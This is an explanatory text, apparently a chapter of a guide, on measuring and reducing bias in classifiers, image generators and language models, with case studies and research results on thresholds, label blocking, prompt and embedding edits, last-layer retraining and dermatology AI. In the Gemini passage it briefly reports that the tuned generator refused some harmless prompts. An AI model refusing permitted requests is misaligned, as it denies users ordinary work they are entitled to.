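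On every dataset and at every permitted gap, that one model was at least as accurate as all the others, within statistical error. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for the lottery, as accepting differences of up to 5 percentage points did in one example.

Fairness training helped on three of the five census tasks, where a model trained with one of the fairness techniques produced the most accurate scores. But the benefit came from better scores, to which thresholds could then be applied, and training with one technique took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

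This is good evidence for trying thresholds first on tabular data, but Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text. They suspect that standard models already come close to the best possible scores on their datasets, and Hardt and colleagues had proved that thresholds are nearly optimal in that case. An image classifier that has seen few people from some group may be much further from the best possible scores. Cruz and Hardt also gave every method the same training data, so their study doesn't show whether thresholds work better than collecting more data.

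### Blocking a label

Sometimes a mistake is so offensive that lowering its rate is not enough. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from applying the label at all. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* quotes a Google executive who also promised longer-term fixes, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces".

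The block was still in place eight years later, when The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) tested search in several photo apps on a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it found were lemurs. Apple's app behaved in much the same way, and found "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

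Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. The block addressed neither problem, but it ensured that the app could not put that label on anyone's photo, however badly the classifier performed. Retraining can't guarantee that. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, pointed out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone. She supported removing the label "at least for a while" because people rarely need to find a gorilla and the mistake does serious harm. Google gave a similar reason for keeping the block.

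Users lost little directly, since few people search their photos for monkeys. The larger problem was that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had fixed the classifier. Google said it had diversified its image datasets. When reporters gave a photo of a gorilla to Google Lens, a newer image-search tool, it didn't name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas, which suggests that the software could recognise them. The test didn't show whether the software would still mistake a person for a gorilla.

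A block also applies only to the product it was added to. According to a former Google employee, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, years after the Photos incident. Google fixed the problem before release.

Blocking therefore makes sense as an immediate response to a label that few people need, if the developer keeps testing the unblocked classifier privately. It is much harder to justify for words that people need, such as those a group uses for itself. A guardrail that blocks harmless mentions of an identity can do more damage than the error it prevents.

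### Asking an image generator for a range of people

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had generated pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

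Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, did not say whether the tuning changed users' prompts, the model's weights or both, so the case is evidence against applying one diversity rule to every request, but not against a particular technique.

Developers can change an image generator's outputs without changing its weights by editing the prompt or the embedding made from it. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the generator then turns random noise into a picture that fits the embedding. In some newer systems, a language model interprets the prompt first, and developers can also change that model's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

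Telling an image generator to be fair does little to reduce its bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) measured bias on a scale from 0, when all groups appear equally often, to 1. The generator Qwen-Image scored 0.859 on plain prompts such as "A botanist". Adding a fixed fairness instruction raised the score to 0.880, while rewriting the user's prompt lowered it only to 0.850.

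The paper's own method, FairPro, has the language model consider which stereotypes each prompt might bring up and write a new system prompt to avoid them. It keeps any trait the user has specified, so "a male art teacher" stays male while his age and ethnicity can vary. Across 1,024 prompts, with ten images each, FairPro lowered the average score from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for another generator, SANA1.5. It improved gender balance more than age balance, and it added only 5% to 23% to the computation. But the scores stayed close to the maximum, so most of the skew remained.

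Naming the group in the prompt works better than asking the model to avoid bias. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate pictures of 100 occupations. Its fairness score for gender is equivalent to twice the smaller gender's share of the pictures. Halving the score gives a share of about 8% with ordinary prompts, 15% when the prompt included a request such as "Please avoid gender bias", and 37% when each prompt was assigned a gender in turn.

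But naming groups in every prompt can repeat Gemini's mistake. When Fu and colleagues tested this method with "a middle ages blacksmith", it produced women as well as men. Their alternative, FairImagen, changes the prompt's embedding. It uses a small set of prompts that mention gender or race to find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ, and removes those directions from the embeddings of new prompts. It then adds some random variation along them, because otherwise the people in the images can look neither clearly male nor clearly female. FairImagen raised the smaller gender's share to 28%, with a small loss of image quality, and kept medieval blacksmiths, popes and kings of France mostly male.

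Fu and colleagues present this as respecting the prompt's context. But the method does so by leaving very strong associations partly in place, and these can be stereotypes as easily as historical facts. The embedding doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer would still need a separate check for prompts about particular times, places and people.

In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) add a direction instead of removing one, much as other researchers steer a language model by adding to its internal activations. To find each direction, they subtract the embedding of a prompt such as "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor" and average the difference over ten occupations. They store 14 directions, for two genders, four races and their combinations, and add one at random for each new picture.

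They tested the directions on four other occupations, with 100 pictures of each, and measured variety on a scale from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to 1, when all groups are equally common. For mechanics drawn by the generator FLUX, gender variety rose from 0.08, equivalent to about one woman in 100 pictures, to 0.99, and race variety rose from 0.08 to 0.93. Other models' average confidence that the picture showed a mechanic fell only from 0.64 to 0.60. The same directions worked less well for nurses, where gender variety rose from 0 to 0.68, equivalent to a split of 18 to 82.

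The strength of the push also has to vary with the prompt. A pictured carpenter changed from male to female at a strength of about 0.75, but a nurse changed from female to male only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures no longer matched the occupation. Because the method shifts the meaning of the whole prompt, it might also give every member of "a team of doctors" the same gender and race.

### When the generator already shows a range

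A repair that helps a very skewed generator can make a more balanced one worse. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that looks up relevant statements in a collection of about 1,200 on stereotypes and cultures. A language model uses them to rewrite the prompt, and a second call to the same model scores the result. The researchers tested the system with 100 prompts about 50 occupations. One measure was the effective number of races, which is the number of equally common races that would give the same variety, up to a maximum of seven.

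| Generator | Effective number of races before | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |

Racial variety rose for the four generators that started with the least and fell for the three that started with the most, all commercial products from Google or OpenAI. The paper also lists GPT-5-image, but its figures are identical to GPT-Image-1's in every row, so they are probably not a separate result. The paper concludes that the method consistently reduces bias across all eight generators, which does not fit these numbers.

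The researchers suspect that the rewritten prompts clash with diversity measures already built into some generators. Another possible reason is that a rewritten prompt can be so specific that every picture made from it tends to show the same kind of person. In their example, the system added "male" and "middle-aged" to a prompt that mentioned neither gender nor age. A developer should therefore measure the unpatched system first, and measure it again whenever the supplier updates the generator.

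### Who chooses the mix

Most of these methods aim for equal shares, but the size of each share depends on how many groups are listed. Black people would make up a quarter of the pictures under Sambandham and Schön's four races, a fifth under Fu and colleagues' five, and a seventh under Park and colleagues' seven. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the right distribution depends on context and remains an open question.

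Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user set each group's share of the pictures. The user can choose equal shares, the real shares in a country or worldwide, or a mix they specify. For real shares, a language model looks up the figures and records its sources and confidence. In one example for "doctor", it returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian and 5.8% Black. The system then divides the pictures among prompts that each name one group. For a batch of 50 with a target of 20% for one group, it would send that group's prompt ten times.

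When the target was an equal share of each skin tone, this method reduced the deviation from that target by 77% on average across 30 occupations in the main generator tested. For high-status jobs such as doctor and chief executive, the share of pictures showing people with one of the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. On three other generators, the average reduction ranged from 69% to 91%.

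Using real shares isn't neutral either, since it carries existing inequalities into the pictures. Nizam and Davis declined to use arrest statistics for "a person suspected of a crime", because those partly reflect how the police work, and used equal shares instead. They also acknowledge that the language model may get its figures wrong and that someone could set a target that excludes a group. Their approach makes the choice visible, so others can dispute it and check whether the pictures match. It doesn't settle what the default should be, and most users of a mass-market product will probably never change it.

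### Whether the generator can draw the group

A target is useful only if the generator responds to it. When Nizam and Davis tested two earlier methods on the same generator, both made the skin tones less even than no repair did. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 93% of people in low-status jobs, where the target was a third. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in the training data often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, which writers treat as the default. By their account, the words "dark skin" therefore change the picture a great deal and "light skin" very little. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues divided their prompts evenly between the genders, the smaller gender's share reached only 37%. Either the generator did not always follow the prompt, or the classifier that counted men and women misread some of the pictures.

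Those classifiers also have coverage gaps. Sambandham and Schön found that their classifier often mistook Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces for Indian ones, so they left both groups out of the study. *KG-FairDiff* reports 395 fewer detected faces after rewriting prompts for Stable Diffusion, and suggests that its detector may miss more faces that don't look Western. The measured gains are therefore least reliable for the groups that most need checking.

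Pictures can include the right number of people from each group and still portray them inaccurately. A generator could show Indian women in a quarter of its pictures of engineers but dress all of them in wedding saris. Nizam and Davis did not test whether naming a skin tone also changes the clothes, setting or expression, and *KG-FairDiff* includes no measure of cultural accuracy. Park and colleagues note that their method does not change the biases inside the generator.

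A developer can sample a few dozen pictures of the group and have people from it judge them, as with a language model's answers. If the pictures are good, the generator can already draw the group, so changing the prompt may be enough. If they are caricatures, a higher target will only produce more of them, and the developer will have to change the weights.

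## Fine-tuning image classifiers on the cases they get wrong

The lightest way to change a classifier's weights is to retrain only its last layer. In a typical image network, this layer has a few thousand of the more than 20 million weights, but they determine how much each feature counts towards the answer. Fine-tuning the whole network can also change the features, but it can easily make them worse if there are few examples of the neglected group.

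### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson turn the test of frozen features into a repair:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on all the training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take a small set of labelled images that the classifier has not trained on. Keep every image from the smallest group and discard images from the others until all groups are the same size.
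3. Run these images through the network, record their features and throw away the old last layer.
4. Train a new last layer on the recorded features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

Their main example is again the bird pictures, a dataset called Waterbirds that other researchers made by pasting cut-out birds onto photos of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Each combination of bird and background is a group, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on about 500 other pictures, roughly 125 per group. They did the same for a classifier that detects blond hair, trained on photos in which few of the blond people were men, and for two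 language tasks.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Overall accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photos | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Abusive comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Overall accuracy falls because these averages weight each group by its share of the training data. If nearly all waterbirds appear on water, the background is a useful clue, and a model that ignores it will make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, a method that changes the objective to favour the group the model does worst on and needs a group label for every training image.

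The repair works because the last layer adds up evidence. Suppose one feature is +1 for a bird that looks like a waterbird and −1 for one that looks like a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the model classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data, the background doesn't predict the type of bird, so training moves the background's weight towards zero and the same picture scores about +1. Real networks behave much like this. On Waterbirds, the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

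Even when the first stage of training included no birds on the "wrong" background, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% by retraining the last layer on a balanced set.

But retraining the last layer works well only if the network has already learned useful features. The Waterbirds network had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. When it started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%, because fewer than 5,000 pictures were too few for it to learn what birds look like. The hair classifier, which had far more photos to learn from, still reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

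Image classifiers often recognise objects by texture rather than shape. In another of their experiments, training a network from scratch corrected this far more than retraining its last layer did. On pictures where texture and shape conflict, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%. However, that network's accuracy on ordinary photos was only 60.3%, compared with 76.0% for the standard network.

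### A harder test on skin lesions

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on a collection of skin-lesion photos. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did, so a classifier could learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. To test this, they pasted patches onto some malignant images. They then retrained the last layer on 60 images from each of four groups.

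| Lesion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65% | 99% |
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 96% |

The model found many more cancers, but its false alarm rate on benign lesions without a patch rose from 6% to 22%. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how harmful an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

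Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image influenced the model's answer. After retraining, the model concentrated more on the lesion, but in some images it still responded to the patch. Some features responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can change how much such a feature counts, but separating its responses to the lesion and the patch would require changing earlier layers. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

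Their figures also suggest that patches were not the main reason the original model missed cancers. It recognised 64% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65% of those with one, so pasting on a patch made almost no difference. A likelier reason is that only 12% of the training images were malignant, which would bias a classifier towards predicting "benign". Retraining on equal numbers of malignant and benign images removes that bias, but lowering the threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant might have achieved much of the same effect. The model may also not have recognised the pasted patches as real ones.

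### Why balance matters more than the procedure

Earlier experiments had found that retraining the last layer on new images helped even when those images seemed as unbalanced as the original training set. If the two-stage procedure itself caused the improvement, developers could skip finding and labelling images from neglected groups.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining works. They found little support for their first hypothesis, which was that ordinary training shrinks the features of all images in a class towards a single average, dominated by the larger groups, and that new images escape this. The features showed little such shrinkage within the usual length of training.

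They then varied the size of the minority groups in both the original training data and the new images, from a twentieth of the majority groups' size to equal size, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on both sets combined. Retraining the last layer improved results substantially only when the new images were better balanced than the original ones, and it worsened results when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and the abusive comments, the result depended almost entirely on the balance of the data in the final stage, much as it did for an ordinary model trained on data with that balance.

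Some of the earlier successes were partly due to factors that weren't obvious. For instance, the standard validation set for Waterbirds is much better balanced than the training set, so anyone who retrained on it was unintentionally balancing the groups.

Another method that needs few group labels gives extra weight to images the original model got wrong. It weights each image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the model gave to the image's labelled class and γ sets how much extra weight mistakes get. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Because the model makes more mistakes on neglected groups, this tends to balance the data. But mislabelled images can also have a low p, so the method is risky if the labels are poor.

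Hill and colleagues still recommend retraining the last layer when a developer can label groups in only a small set of images. This requires fewer labels and less computation, but the developer still has to find the images. Equal group sizes are also not always best, since worst-group accuracy on the sentence task fell as the groups approached equal size.

### Overcoming a biased starting point

These experiments began with plenty of training data, but a developer who adapts a pretrained network often has only a few hundred or a few thousand images, and the network may carry biases from its earlier training. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned all the layers of such networks. In their tests on eye bags and household objects, modest changes to the fine-tuning set could correct much of the bias. They also deliberately built biased networks to find out when the bias persists after fine-tuning.

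To create a strong spurious correlation, they trained a network from scratch to tell men from women in celebrity photos. As controls, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 photos to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as glasses or earrings, and compared the false-positive rates for men and women.

For four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), starting from the gender network produced a larger gap than starting from the worst control. The bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or was harder to see than gender. More fine-tuning data weakened the bias. With about 512 photos for earrings and 4,096 for eye bags, the starting network no longer mattered.

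Starting from random weights usually gave a smaller gap than starting from the gender network, but the classifier was much less accurate when data was scarce. This favours keeping the pretrained network and changing the fine-tuning data.

Developers who can't collect new photos can give more weight to some of the photos they already have. In the eye-bag test, reweighting the photos as if women made up 40% of the people with eye bags, instead of 20%, cut the difference in false-positive rates from 45 percentage points to 17. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.86. Collecting new photos had cut the difference to 5 points, so reweighting achieved much of the same benefit, but it can't supply variety that the existing photos lack.

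The results were less consistent on photos of everyday scenes, where the task was to spot objects such as chairs. Wang and Russakovsky always found some mix of 5,000 fine-tuning photos that reduced the gap without lowering accuracy, but making the mix more balanced did not always reduce the gap. A developer would have to try several mixes and choose one using separate validation data.

For under-representation, they treated two attributes as different appearances of one category, such as blond and brown hair as "light hair". They trained one network to recognise only the first appearance and another to recognise only the second, then fine-tuned both on 128 photos with equal numbers of each appearance. On the second appearance, the network originally trained on the first scored 0.124 lower on AUROC than the one originally trained on the second.

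They next tested how much fine-tuning data it would take to make up for this, raising the neglected appearance's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30%. The disadvantaged network then matched the other in six of 12 pairs of attributes with 128 photos, and in eight with 1,024. So fine-tuning often made up for a gap in the earlier training, but at a 30% share, even the larger set was not enough in a third of cases.

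### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

The best-known medical example of this repair comes from dermatology. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photos of lesions from Stanford's clinics. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement of a photo. The set contains 208 photos of light skin (types I–II on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale), 207 of dark skin (types V–VI) and 241 of skin in between. About a quarter of the lesions in both the light and dark groups were malignant.

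They tested three existing classifiers and fine-tuned the two whose weights they could obtain. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Classifier | Original test | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

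Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm found 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. After fine-tuning, the gap in AUROC between light and dark skin had closed, and both classifiers had improved on both groups. They still scored well below their results on their original tests.

Biopsy labels probably mattered here, because labels based on the photos alone would have been less accurate for dark skin. Three dermatologists who judged the same photos also did worse on dark skin, with a combined AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 on light skin.

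They also retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods meant to make models more robust, including Group DRO, and none reduced the gap. They take this as evidence that the gap came from the lack of diverse data. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they set the methods to even out performance across image sources rather than skin tones.

The test of fine-tuning was also very small. They split the photos at random 20 times, each time using 60% for training, 20% to choose the best version and 20% for testing, and averaged the results. Each test set therefore had about 131 photos, including roughly ten cancers on dark skin. Ranking one of those cancers last instead of first would lower the AUROC for dark skin by about 0.1. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split drew on the same few dozen cancers from the same clinics.

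The results after fine-tuning are also all AUROCs, which don't show how many cancers a classifier would catch in practice. Before fine-tuning, HAM 10000 had the highest AUROC of the three, yet at its usual threshold it found only 6% of cancers. A developer would have to reset the threshold and check the missed cancers in each group separately.

### Skin tone or disease?

The dataset's light and dark groups also differed in the kinds of cancer they contained. Common types such as melanoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. A classifier that had rarely seen the uncommon types would do worse on the dark group even if skin tone made no difference.

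When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark). DeepDerm still scored 0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark, and HAM 10000 scored 0.75 and 0.62, though 16 cancers are too few for a precise estimate. Skin tone and rare disease probably each explain part of the original gap. Fine-tuning on the whole set could have repaired both parts and also adapted the classifiers to ordinary clinic photos. HAM 10000 had been trained only on magnified images from a dermatoscope.

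Colour contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin may matter too. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) scored this contrast for each lesion and found that classifiers did better when it was high. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between high and low contrast, as well as the gap between skin tones. This is a useful check on the method, but it reuses the same photos, so it isn't independent evidence that the repair works elsewhere.

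A larger study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), also found that a classifier's errors in new settings were associated with certain skin conditions but not with patients' demographics. Resampling the test images to match the mix of conditions in the training data brought accuracy in the new settings closer together. This made the comparison fairer but doesn't help a patient with a rare disease. Fine-tuning the whole model with more examples of the rarer conditions gave similar accuracy without resampling.

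In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes. They froze four networks and trained a new last layer on each dataset. A network trained only to recognise skin cancers and similar growths scored 0.62 on those conditions, averaged over the categories. It scored 0.21 on a set dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions it had not trained on. Guessing among the seven categories would score about 0.14. On the Stanford photos, the difference between the best- and worst-served skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the network, and dark skin was not always the worst served.

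Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone, but the two figures are hard to compare because one comes from a choice among seven categories and the other from a choice between benign and malignant. The skin-tone test also had only 55 to 77 photos per group. They had already fitted each classifier's last layer to the new data, so the skin-tone figure measures the gap that remained after a light repair, not the gap in the classifier as its developer released it.

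Their results are more useful for judging when training only a new last layer will work. With just ten labelled photos per category, a new last layer scored 0.41 on a network pretrained on a broad range of skin images. On the cancer-only network it scored 0.19, and using the full training set raised that only to 0.21. Even a general network with no dermatology-specific training did better. The cancer-only network had apparently lost, or never learned, the features that distinguish one rash from another. In that situation, changing the starting network makes more sense than collecting more photos for the last layer. They did not test whether fine-tuning all of the cancer-only network's layers would have solved the problem.

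### Gaps that remain in practice

Disparities in dermatology AI persisted after the Stanford experiment. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined the results of 18 studies published between 2020 and 2025, only six of which reported results by skin tone. The AUROC was 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker skin. The review suggests that the gap is still common in published systems. It doesn't contradict the finding that fine-tuning can close a gap, because it didn't examine whether developers had tried to repair their systems.

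Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, gave 554 of the Stanford photos and their diagnoses to a custom version of ChatGPT, then tested it on the other 102. It did no better than the standard version, but this is weak evidence against fine-tuning. They built the custom version with ChatGPT's own tools and an old model, GPT-4o, and "instructed" it to fine-tune itself, which probably left the weights unchanged.

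Making a classifier equally accurate across skin tones may not make patients' diagnoses equally accurate. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed hundreds of doctors photos of skin diseases, then offered them suggestions from a classifier that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. Before seeing the suggestions, both dermatologists and general doctors were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The suggestions raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the gap between light and dark skin among general doctors. Developers whose tools advise people should therefore check for gaps in those people's decisions as well as in the tool's.

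### Choosing the images and the layers

The number of images needed for the repair depends mostly on which features the network has already learned. With a good dermatology network, ten images per category were enough to get most of the performance that training the last layer could achieve. About 125 per group were enough for Waterbirds. If the network hasn't learned the necessary features, training the last layer on a few hundred more images will not add them.

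Testing can require more images than training does. A developer needs about 60 cancers from the group in the test set to estimate a detection rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and about 250 to estimate it to within 5 points. A team that has only 50 cancers on dark skin can fine-tune on some of them, but it will have too few left to measure the result precisely.

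With a few hundred balanced images, retraining the last layer is usually the best first step. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different amounts of the network on the balanced set and compared worst-group accuracy.

| Part of the network retrained on balanced images | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
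| Whole network, starting from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Whole network, starting from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The network already had suitable features for these tasks, so changing more layers mostly added chances for error. Fine-tuning more layers makes more sense when the images differ a lot from those the network trained on, as clinic photos do from magnified ones. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on about 390 photos and still saw gains. They randomly rotated, cropped, blurred and blended the photos, which helped make up for the small size of the set.

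The last layer should be trained on examples the network has not already seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training examples, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% instead of 88.3% on classifying blond hair, and 58.0% instead of 70.1% on detecting abusive comments. The network had partly memorised its few examples from the small groups, so their features no longer resembled those of new examples from the same groups. A developer with no spare data can keep the small group out of the first stage of training and use it only for the last layer, which raised the two scores to 89.0% and 66.5%. This is safe only when the network can learn the features it needs for the small group from the other groups.

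It also seems better to discard surplus images from large groups than to repeat images from small ones. On blond hair, a last layer trained on equal-sized groups reached 88.3%, while one trained by sampling small groups more often reached 67.7%. They also differed in other ways, such as the penalty on the weights, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. The penalty matters because the last layer has 2,048 features but only about 500 training images, so without it some features will fit the small group by chance. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%.

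A model that has overfit to a small group may do almost perfectly on the group's training images but much worse on new ones. Its accuracy on the group may also change a lot when the developer retrains it on a different random subset, which is one reason to average several runs. To detect either problem, the developer needs test images that weren't used for training or for choosing the settings, and should keep each patient's photos together in either the training set or the test set. The 656 Stanford photos came from only 570 patients, so a random split by photo could put the same person in both sets. Testing on images from another clinic also helps, since a model that is fair at one hospital can be unfair at another.

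## Post-training language models to reduce stereotypes

The image classifiers that were easiest to repair had already learned the right features and only needed to weigh them differently. A language model with stereotypes, by contrast, has learned associations that shouldn't affect its output, and developers usually try to suppress these in post-training. How well this works depends on whether the bias is explicit (it appears when a prompt names a group) or implicit (it appears when a prompt only hints at one).

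### When a model learns stereotypes

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Many came from OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints from the first steps of pretraining to the finished chat models.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. They calculated the model's probability for each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so 50% means no overall preference. They used two collections of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 pairs covering race, gender, religion, age and other traits, and StereoSet, which has 2,106.

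For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. It then changed little, even in post-training. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps. The model's general language ability also improved quickly over the same period.

Yahia and colleagues think that stereotypes and language ability develop together because the model learns both from which words appear near each other. To check, they counted how often the words in each test pair occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the pretraining text. Before training, these counts did not predict the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly when the counts favored it more. This correlation fits their explanation, but a direct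 test would remove some of those word pairings from the text and retrain the model.

The bias score must also reflect the wording or length of the sentences. Before any training, when the model could not have learned any stereotypes, it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the pairs about religion and 27% of those about sexual orientation. Changes in the score are therefore more informative than its level.

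### What post-training leaves in place

A model could change internally even if its score stayed the same, so Yahia and colleagues also compared how base models and their post-trained versions produce a stereotyped preference. They used activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activations from one run into another.

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair, record its activations and measure how strongly it prefers the stereotype.
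2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, such as "Italy". This weakens the preference, because the model can no longer tell which group the sentence is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activation at one word and one layer. Measure how much of the lost preference returns.

Suppose the preference is 0.10 in the normal run, 0.04 with noise and 0.07 after restoring one activation. Restoring that activation has recovered (0.07 − 0.04) / (0.10 − 0.04), or half, of what the noise removed. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the preference arises.

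They then swapped the restored activations between the base model and the post-trained model. The swapped activations worked about as well as each model's own, although they should have worked poorly if post-training had changed how the model represents the stereotype. This held for stereotypes about gender, race and professions in three model families.

The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

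This is good evidence that ordinary post-training does not erase the associations, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. But post-training usually changes the weights only a little, so borrowed activations might work just as well for many abilities unrelated to bias.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on bias with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 models. Biases should be similar across models that share a dataset if they come from the fine-tuning data, or across models that share a base if they come from pretraining.

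They gave each model a score for 32 biases. Most were errors of reasoning rather than social stereotypes, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They then measured how well different ways of grouping the models fit these scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.10, by fine-tuning data 0.03, and at random 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

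The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.10 still indicates weak grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that the data was responsible. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. This may have increased the base model's influence, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models had been fully fine-tuned.

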